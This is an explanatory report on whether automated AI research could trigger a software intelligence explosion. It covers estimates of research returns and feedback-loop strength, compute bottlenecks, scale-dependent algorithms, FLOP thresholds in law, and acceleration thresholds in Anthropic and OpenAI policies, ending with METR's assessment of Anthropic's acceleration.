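Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is the share of simulations that ended in an explosion, which depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of the simulations, and its growth rate affected the outcome most. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Learning that growth rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24 per cent.

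The model leaves out the compute needed to train new models and run experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage of compute for either would stop an explosion. It also treats an AI system with better judgement than any human researcher about which ideas to pursue as only more efficient at that task, though such judgement could cause an explosion and is central to some forecasts. The model was built to describe research that people still take part in. If AI systems soon do all of the research, the capability condition no longer applies, and an explosion again depends on whether r exceeds 1.

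### How strong the loop is now

AI systems currently do only part of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore try to measure the strength of the loop as it runs today. They multiply three quantities:

loop strength = returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent. If the product of the three elasticities exceeds 1, progress accelerates even when the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. The first elasticity is r. When AI does all the research and its labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency, the product of the other two is 1, so the condition is again r > 1. Today the product of those two is less than 1. If r is 1.2 and a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises research effort by only 0.5 per cent,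 the product of all three is 0.6, which is below the threshold.

Their preliminary calculation happens to imply about that figure. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. For progress to keep accelerating itself, each one-point gain would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, systems that write and test programs largely on their own. Dividing 9 by 15 gives 0.6.

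A ten-point gain on the index would make research 2.4 times as productive at the estimated rate, compared with 4 times at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to reach the threshold, but that it seems to be getting stronger. Two of them, writing in July for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose". They were least certain about how strongly better models speed up algorithmic progress, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

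A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. Suppose that companies keep adding people and chips at a steady rate, and that the loop's strength stays at m. Those additions cause some progress, which causes m times as much further progress, and so on. In the long run, efficiency grows 1/(1 − m) times as fast as it would without the loop, or 2.5 times as fast if m is 0.6. This is the same formula Turing gave for the ideas in a sub-critical mind.

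The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he says that on the best current data it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength is based on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who calculate that the loop falls short by a factor of only 1.7. If he measures strength as they do, his loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 and speeds up progress by a factor of at most 1.25. One more point on the index would then make research only 1.5 to 3 per cent more productive, unless the other two quantities account for part of the gap.

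The model is the same, so the disagreement is probably about the inputs, particularly how much AI now contributes to research. Cunningham and colleagues start from reports about engineers. Naam puts more weight on data from OpenAI. According to a summary by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, those data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. An engineer who writes programs twice as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment or a decision, so figures for engineers could well exaggerate the gain to research as a whole. But evidence about the past year goes out of date quickly if the loop is strengthening, and METR's reviewers of Anthropic's internal data guess that AI caused most of that company's recent acceleration. Naam himself says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

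The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. Noahpinion reports their finding that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more resources than the last. They conclude from an economic model of the self-improvement loop that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

This conclusion weakens the case for an explosion less than it seems to. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, and every estimate in this section already assumes that. Even at r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.8 times as much research effort as the one before to take the same amount of time. This increase rules out acceleration only if the effort needed more than doubles each time. Garicano and Imas's finding therefore makes an explosion less likely, but how much less depends on the size of β relative to λ.

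### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the estimates describe different stages of automation. Eth and Davidson ask what happens once AI does all the research. Tadepalli asks where the process leads if AI takes over more tasks at the recent rate. Cunningham and colleagues, and apparently Naam, ask about the present mixture of people and machines. A loop strength of 0.6 today, or even 0.2, is compatible with an r of 1.2 at full automation, because research effort should respond more strongly to capability as people do less of the work.

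They also count research effort differently. Tadepalli's main figure uses only staff numbers. Cunningham and colleagues include compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, which has grown faster than staff and so tends to lower the estimated returns. The measures of efficiency differ too, since most earlier estimates for language models concern the efficiency of training, while half of Tadepalli's comes from the efficiency of running the models.

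A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training requires two processes whose costs add up. Each accounts for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes free, training is only twice as efficient. The loop could appear to sustain itself while that process improves, but it would then stall because AI can't improve the other one. They expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to be better at work that is easy to check, such as making a program run faster, than at inventing a new network design.

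Acceleration could also remain confined to AI research. In the model, only abilities that help improve algorithms contribute to the feedback loop. Abilities that matter elsewhere in the economy may gain less and less from better algorithms, for instance because data on the relevant work is missing. Algorithmic efficiency could then rise ever faster while AI's ability to run a hospital, for example, improved much more slowly.

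Loops outside software, by contrast, make explosive growth more likely. A more capable AI earns money, which pays for chips and further research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop does. In one of their simulations, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. A software r slightly below 1 therefore need not rule out explosive growth, although loops that include building factories take longer to complete.

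### A large jump below the threshold

Even without help from other sectors, a lot could still happen with r below 1. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because AI works faster and never stops. This would increase research effort without changing r.

Suppose that AI systems replace a fixed number of human researchers one for one and each does 50 times the work. Progress speeds up at once. If r is below 1 it then slows down, and eventually returns to the pace at which it started. By that time, Jones's equation implies that efficiency has risen by a factor of

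50^(r/(1 − r))

The gain is 50-fold for r = 0.5 and 50⁴-fold, or about 6-million-fold, for r = 0.8. If λ is 0.6 and efficiency was doubling every six months beforehand, the pace at first rises about tenfold, and the 6-million-fold gain takes a little over four years instead of the eleven it would have taken at the old pace.

These figures assume that efficiency can rise that far and that nothing else runs short. A gain in efficiency is also not the same as a gain in intelligence. But such a process might still qualify as an intelligence explosion in Hutter's sense, even though it slows down from its first month. In the example where the first doubling takes six months, a loop with an r of 1.2 and no initial jump would take 3.6 years to make a millionfold gain. Over the first few years, the size of the initial jump can matter as much as whether r is above or below the threshold.

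## Whether a fixed stock of chips would stop the loop

In the calculations of returns to research, AI contributes mostly by thinking, which takes less computing power as software improves. But AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it, which also takes chips. If a company could not get more chips, its artificial researchers might have to wait to use the ones it had.

Suppose a data centre like Colossus uses half its chips to run AI researchers, each needing 10^15 FLOP/s, and the other half for experiments. It can then run 100,000 researchers. At their rated speed, the experiment chips can do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP a year. That is enough for six training runs as large as the largest known run of 2025, or about 6,300 runs a thousandth of that size. If better software cuts the computing power each researcher needs to a tenth, the data centre can run a million researchers,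 but still only six full-size training runs a year.

Tom Davidson explains the objection that a fixed stock of chips would stop the loop, then argues against it, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). According to the objection, more researchers can speed up progress for a while by planning experiments better. But once they are making the best possible use of the chips, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find and each discovery takes more experiments than the last.

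### How high the ceiling is

To make this exact, economists use a formula for combining two inputs:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of thinking, and Y is the pace of software progress. All three start at 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much experiments matter relative to thinking, and the exponent ρ (rho) determines how well one can replace the other.

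The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), restates ρ in a form that one can estimate from prices. If σ is 2, a company responds to a 1 per cent rise in wages, relative to the price of compute, by using 2 per cent more compute per worker. Inputs with a σ above 1 are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Inputs with a σ below 1, and so a negative ρ, are complements. Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 measures substitution between different research tasks, rather than between compute and workers.

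Now keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights this is 0.5^(1/ρ):

| ρ | σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
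| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

So the same chips allow progress to become twice as fast or a thousand times as fast, depending on ρ. But ten times as much thinking makes progress only 1.8 to 3.2 times as fast in every row, so the first gains from AI researchers would be weak evidence of where the ceiling is.

Researchers at Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Davidson had heard of economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings between roughly 2 and 100.

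The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on compute. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill guess that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at leading AI companies. Setting α to two-thirds lowers the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6.

Even without a ceiling, a fixed stock of chips could prevent acceleration. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), so doubling the amount of thinking multiplies research effort by only 2^(1−α). The loop then accelerates only if r × (1 − α) exceeds 1. If α is two-thirds, r must be above 3, and all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are lower than that. Their highest, 1.89 for language models, gives a product of 0.63.

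### What four companies did

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. Their data covered DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. They compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips.

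Their first version of the model uses raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments that a company can run near the size of its largest models, which they calculate as research compute divided by training compute. It gives a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

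The two results are opposite because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Throughout the period, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. In the first version, compute was getting cheaper, and companies spent more on it, as one would expect if it could replace labour. In the second, the price of a full-size experiment was rising faster than wages, and companies kept paying for these experiments, as one would expect if they could not do without them.

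Whitfill and Wu also repeated the estimates with different data and methods:

| Variation | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 is below 1, which makes the inputs complements. With equal weights, it implies a ceiling of around 300 times the starting pace, so progress could still accelerate greatly before reaching it.

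A bigger problem is that nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one-third of training compute every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But Transformer cites research that found most research and development compute went to internal research and producing data, not to final training runs. A different constant fraction would not change the estimates. If the fraction changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because a constant fraction means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which leaves only headcount to vary after the regression controls for training compute.

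Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The data for the first is better, but adding training compute to the regression completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first were correct. The choice matters for the loop because if σ is above 1, acceleration requires only that r exceed 1. If σ is below 1, sustained acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If ideas did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could also cause an explosion.

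### More experiments from the same chips

Davidson's most important reply is that progress depends on the number of experiments, not the amount of compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Efficiency then multiplies both inputs, K and L. When both double, Y doubles whatever the value of ρ, so the ceiling disappears and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1.

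This works only if experiments at a fixed level of ability remain useful. A sceptic can say that researchers need experiments near the frontier, and that better algorithms do not allow more of them, because the frontier model improves along with the test models. In the data centre example, there would still be enough computing power for only six full-size runs.

Davidson has two answers. First, researchers may be able to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

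The second answer is good evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.8, because the number of researchers was growing quickly at the same time and could have made up for part of the shortage. Josephson (2025) adds, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that an experiment on hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips is small compared with the training run of a leading model but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier. Progress may have continued because mid-sized experiments kept growing, which they could not do with a fixed stock of chips.

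Whitfill and Wu add a qualification to the first answer. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many on the same chips. But this is a one-time gain, so it does not affect whether progress keeps accelerating unless AI systems continue to get better at learning from ever smaller experiments.

Choosing better experiments could help in the same way. AI researchers could think longer about each design, stop failing runs early and optimise every part of the software. Davidson points out that a washing-machine factory would gain much less from such measures, so manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research. The economic estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Over longer periods economists find values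 of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because people invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast AI systems might adapt their research like this in days.

Those estimates cover the effect of adding workers but not of improving them. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. That guess, from only eight people, is as large as the maximum speed-up the manufacturing figure would allow from unlimited labour.

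Davidson concluded that ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0, largely by asking which ceilings seemed believable. After talking to AI researchers, he found a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so the range reflects their intuitions and his own rather than a separate measurement. He expected compute to have little effect on an explosion until its later stages. But in the table above, a thousandfold increase in thinking speeds up progress 10 times if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if it is 0, which is already a considerable difference.

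He put the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40 per cent, defining an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

### Methods that work better at scale

Fixed chips could slow progress by limiting the size of training runs, as well as the number of experiments. Some methods are scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage over older methods grows with the size of the training run. A scale-independent method might halve the compute needed at every size, while a scale-dependent one might reduce it sixfold for a tiny model and a thousandfold for a huge one.

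Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of past progress was of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a fairly weak transformer, and 29 times as much to match a better one. They also trained transformers without four improvements that developers had adopted since 2017. These were a little less efficient, by about the same factor at every size.

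They then extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023, at around 10^22 FLOP, and broke down the gain in efficiency since the LSTM:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance of model size and text (the Chinchilla rule) | 3.7-fold |
| Scale-independent improvements | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The total is about half that in the version of the study Tadepalli used, which shows how sensitive such extrapolations are. The first two changes are scale-dependent and together account for 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings of efficiency. At the smallest scales, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold, even after adding estimates from other studies.

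Measured efficiency can therefore rise for years without any new discovery. Suppose developers use one fixed transformer design and make their training runs larger every year. Each model's efficiency advantage over an LSTM of the same size will be greater than the last model's. In an example from the study, efficiency measured against the LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, while efficiency measured against an ordinary transformer does not grow. A company with a fixed stock of chips could not get this part of the gain for long, because its training runs would soon stop growing.

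The evidence has large gaps. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho points out that Gundlach and colleagues used at most 10^18 FLOP in their experiments, and under 10^17 for LSTMs, but drew conclusions about runs up to 100,000 times larger. When they varied the measured difference in scaling by 25 per cent either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But they ran no experiments on data quality or on training after pretraining. Ho thinks better data explains much of recent progress, partly because models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute.

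Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago also found modest gains at small scale. In a model with 165 million parameters, three improvements that work at any size together cut compute by a factor of about 3.5. They estimated the transformer's advantage at large scale at 10 to 50 times, based on a review of published work. But they tested only one model size, so most of their evidence that the larger gains depend on scale comes from the review.

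Scale also affects which methods researchers can discover. Ho interprets the experiments as showing that the transformer was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, which a single B200 can perform in half a second at its rated speed. Researchers could therefore see that the transformer was better in a small experiment, although they needed large training runs to get most of the benefit. The Chinchilla rule, by contrast, has almost no advantage over the rule it replaced at the sizes where researchers tested the older rule. Other methods look good in small tests but fail in large ones. For example, removing poor text from the training data may help a small model but harm a model trained with enough compute.

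### A concession that could halve r

In the September 2026 article on data bottlenecks for Forethought, Davidson accepted that scale-dependent methods could be a serious obstacle. He wrote that algorithms might improve half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, which he thought could "very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. His best guess for r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and even Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 would fall just below 1.

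Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows where a factor of two could come from. It uses an extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, doubling about every 7 months. For runs that stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

Halving may be too generous. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the transformer, and without it the doubling time would be far longer. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Other studies estimated that gain at 7 or 20 times for large runs and found that it increases with scale.

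Many estimates of r also assume that software becomes three times as efficient each year, but Ho's best guess is ten times, with a plausible range from 2 to 50. Replacing 3 with 10 roughly doubles r, which would cancel the halving. Ho still concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, because he expects strong compute bottlenecks. Despite their different arguments, he gives a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year about a 15 per cent chance, which is within the range Davidson gave in 2025.

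Better data might also let progress continue on a fixed stock of chips. If AI systems could improve models mainly by writing better training problems, they might not need larger training runs. But the value of better data could depend on the size of the training run, and nobody has measured this well enough to know.

### Experiments on experiments

Ho and Whitfill have proposed ways to test these questions directly. One is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group improves an algorithm. Random assignment would avoid a weakness of company data, where the firms with the most chips may also have the best researchers. Another is to develop methods in small training runs and test whether they still work in large ones. Few organisations have enough compute to do this at the scale of a leading training run.

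The compute budgets in the first test would have to differ widely. With equal weights, quadrupling compute while keeping the researchers the same multiplies progress by 1.6 if ρ is −1, 1.9 if it is −0.2, and 2 if it is 0. Ordinary differences between research teams could easily hide gaps this small. A hundredfold difference in compute would multiply progress by 2, 6 and 10, which are much easier to tell apart.

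AI agents make such tests cheaper, and several research projects in 2026 gave agents a limited budget to work with. In *RSIGym* (2026), an agent must divide a budget among generating data, training models and evaluating them. The experimenters can change the budget without changing the task or the environment, which is close to what Ho and Whitfill want. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well an AI system chooses experiments. The system has 40 hours on one H100 chip to get the best score it can, and a separate coding agent runs the experiments it proposes, so that judgement is tested apart from programming skill. Because *TasteVal* uses a single fixed budget, it cannot show how far better judgement would substitute for more compute.

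*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports on 312 runs. Among runs with the same agent and model, those that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55. But the agents chose how much compute to use, and an agent may continue because its search is already going well. The runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed all 40 allowed experiments, using methods that needed less compute. This is a small example of getting more experiments from the same compute, although these runs also tended to score lower.

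All three projects work at a tiny fraction of a leading company's scale. Leading companies already know which ideas from small experiments still worked in large ones and how much compute each research team had. In a discussion for Forethought, Davidson and Tillman argue for publishing such data.

### Is there a minimum stock?

None of the conditions for acceleration in this section depends on the number of chips. As in Jones's equation, more chips make progress faster but do not turn a loop that fizzles out into one that accelerates. If there is a ceiling, it rises in proportion to the number of chips.

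If near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, even the pace of progress may not depend on total compute. A company that gets a hundred times as many chips and uses them to train a model a hundred times as large can run no more full-size experiments than before, though it could run more by training a smaller model. The pace would then depend on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which a minimum in FLOP would not capture.

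Methods that depend on scale could create a minimum amount of compute. Reinforcement learning, for instance, needs a model that succeeds at least sometimes, because otherwise there are no successes to reinforce. According to Forethought, several studies suggest that small models learn little from it or stop improving much earlier than large ones, but no study gives a clean formula for how the benefit depends on compute.

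The same notes suggest that each increase in scale might make new methods worth using. If an explosion began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, there might be many improvements to find that do not work at 10^27. In that case r could rise with the stock of chips, and an explosion might have a threshold in the size of that stock after all. This is speculation about methods nobody has found, and the threshold cannot be calculated from past progress.

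Better methods could also lower the amount of compute required. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was competitive with leading models of its time, in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used 30.8 million, on more powerful chips, for the largest version of Llama 3.1. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most valuable improvements work best at large scale, so even methods that need a lot of compute can reduce the amount required.

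## Thresholds in law and company policy

Nobody can yet say how much compute an intelligence explosion would need, but several laws already use thresholds in FLOP to decide which AI developers must follow extra safety rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have also included thresholds for the pace of AI research in their own policies, and these are more directly relevant to an intelligence explosion.

### Laws that count operations

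The forerunner of these laws was an executive order that US President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about any training run of more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

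The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also change the threshold, or apply the same duties to a model below it.

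California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, returned to 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Anyone who releases a model above this threshold must publish a report on it, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They have to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, where AI research would be automated first. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

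None of these laws presents its threshold as the start of an intelligence explosion. The AI Act's preamble lists models "training other models" among the possible risks, but the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP does not come from any estimate of when that would become dangerous. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European threshold therefore covered the best models of the time, and the American one was set to cover their successors.

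### A limit meant to prevent superintelligence

One proposed treaty does aim to stop an intelligence explosion. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal but monitored. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10^23 FLOP.

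| Rule | Training compute | Effect of crossing it | Largest known run of 2025, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | Report to the government | 5 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify, test, reduce risks | 50 |
| California, New York | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report incidents | 5 |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 | Prohibited | 500 |

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, but they do not claim that superintelligence becomes possible at that level. The limit is far below the leading training runs because nobody knows where the danger begins, and because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10^24 FLOP can match the largest run of 2025 in less than six years, or in less than three if efficiency rises tenfold a year. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because such research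 would gradually make the limit ineffective.

The treaty would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even at their full rated speed, 16 of these chips would take two years to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP. Someone who secretly linked many small clusters could exceed the limit faster.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made a more modest case for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They called compute a crude measure of risk, but thought it was the best one available for choosing which models regulators should examine first. Larger training runs generally produce more capable models. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will take before they start it, and an inspector can check the figure from the number of chips and the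 hours they ran. A developer who stays under the threshold to avoid the rules usually has to accept a weaker model. Heim and Koessler argued that compute should only trigger closer examination, and that tests of the model itself should determine what safeguards it needs.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, replied in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. She gave the example of Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. At six FLOP per parameter per token, Falcon's training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama's about 7 × 10^23. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have covered Falcon but not Llama, the stronger model. Hooker recommended thresholds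 that move with the frontier, combined with other measures of risk.

For a filter, missing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than flagging a safe one. Examining Falcon unnecessarily would have wasted some testing effort, but a dangerous model below the threshold might not be examined. Developments since 2024 have made it more likely that a dangerous model will be missed.

Training a model to a given level of ability now takes less compute. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the largest version of Llama 3.1, which was about equally capable, took 3.8 × 10^25, so only Llama was above the European threshold. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, can reduce the compute further. In January 2025, DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to pass on much of the ability of its reasoning model R1 to far smaller models. The New York legislature's original version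 of the RAISE Act would have covered distilled models too if their compute had cost more than $5 million.

Models also use more computation to answer questions than they used to. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better on hard problems when it used more computation at run time. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason counts towards California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but the computation behind each answer does not. So two models with the same training compute could produce very different results.

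These laws leave out even more when the concern is self-improvement, because the feedback loop also depends on compute for experiments and for running AI systems as researchers, and the Californian definition counts neither. A company could stay just below 10^26 operations and still run a hundred thousand copies of its model as researchers. Heim and Koessler could fairly answer that companies with enough chips for this usually train very large models too, so the filter would probably cover them anyway, but it would not measure how fast their research was accelerating.

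### Two companies' thresholds on pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does set a threshold on acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress across models, on these conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at baseline.
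- The comparison is both with the pace expected without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic has seen without such help.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

A doubled pace would not by itself show that an explosion had begun. In the growth equation, doubling k doubles the pace whatever the growth exponent p is, so progress could run at twice its old speed for decades without speeding up further. The last condition comes closest to a threshold on the rate because it depends on whether the acceleration would continue, but it specifies no number and requires a judgement about the future.

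Doubling the pace of progress also takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, explains why in her blog post *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If larger training runs and better methods contribute equally to the growth of effective compute, and AI speeds up only the improvement in methods, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. If methods contribute twice as much as larger runs, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

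Cotra assumes a ρ of 0 and equal weights for labour and experiments in the previous section's formula. Research labour then has to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for uncertainty, she takes a speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Since ideas get harder to find as research advances, she raises her rough estimate to 10 times.

With the manufacturing estimate for ρ of about −0.4, a threefold speed-up would take about 22 times the labour. It would be impossible with a ρ of −1, because the speed-up could not exceed a factor of two. So if AI did double a company's overall progress, the lowest ceilings on a software intelligence explosion would be hard to believe.

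The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be an AI agent better than any human research scientist. The other would be several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, so that an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 would take about four weeks.

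OpenAI's "Critical" level thus requires a fivefold pace, while Anthropic's threshold requires a twofold one. OpenAI committed to halting further development at "Critical" until it had worked out adequate safeguards. At Anthropic's threshold, according to Zinner, the company plans to record all critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and do ambitious security research. Anthropic's policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following on its own.

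### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", below its threshold. It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on the blog thezvi. Anthropic still did not consider its threshold met.

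In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

METR published a much closer look on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The team interviewed about 15 people and saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, past efficiency gains, spending on AI agents and records of research that AI had done by itself. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld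 information it considered too sensitive.

METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares growth in the scores of Anthropic's models before and after October 2025. The result depends on which models and methods go into it:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
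| Other choices of data and method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

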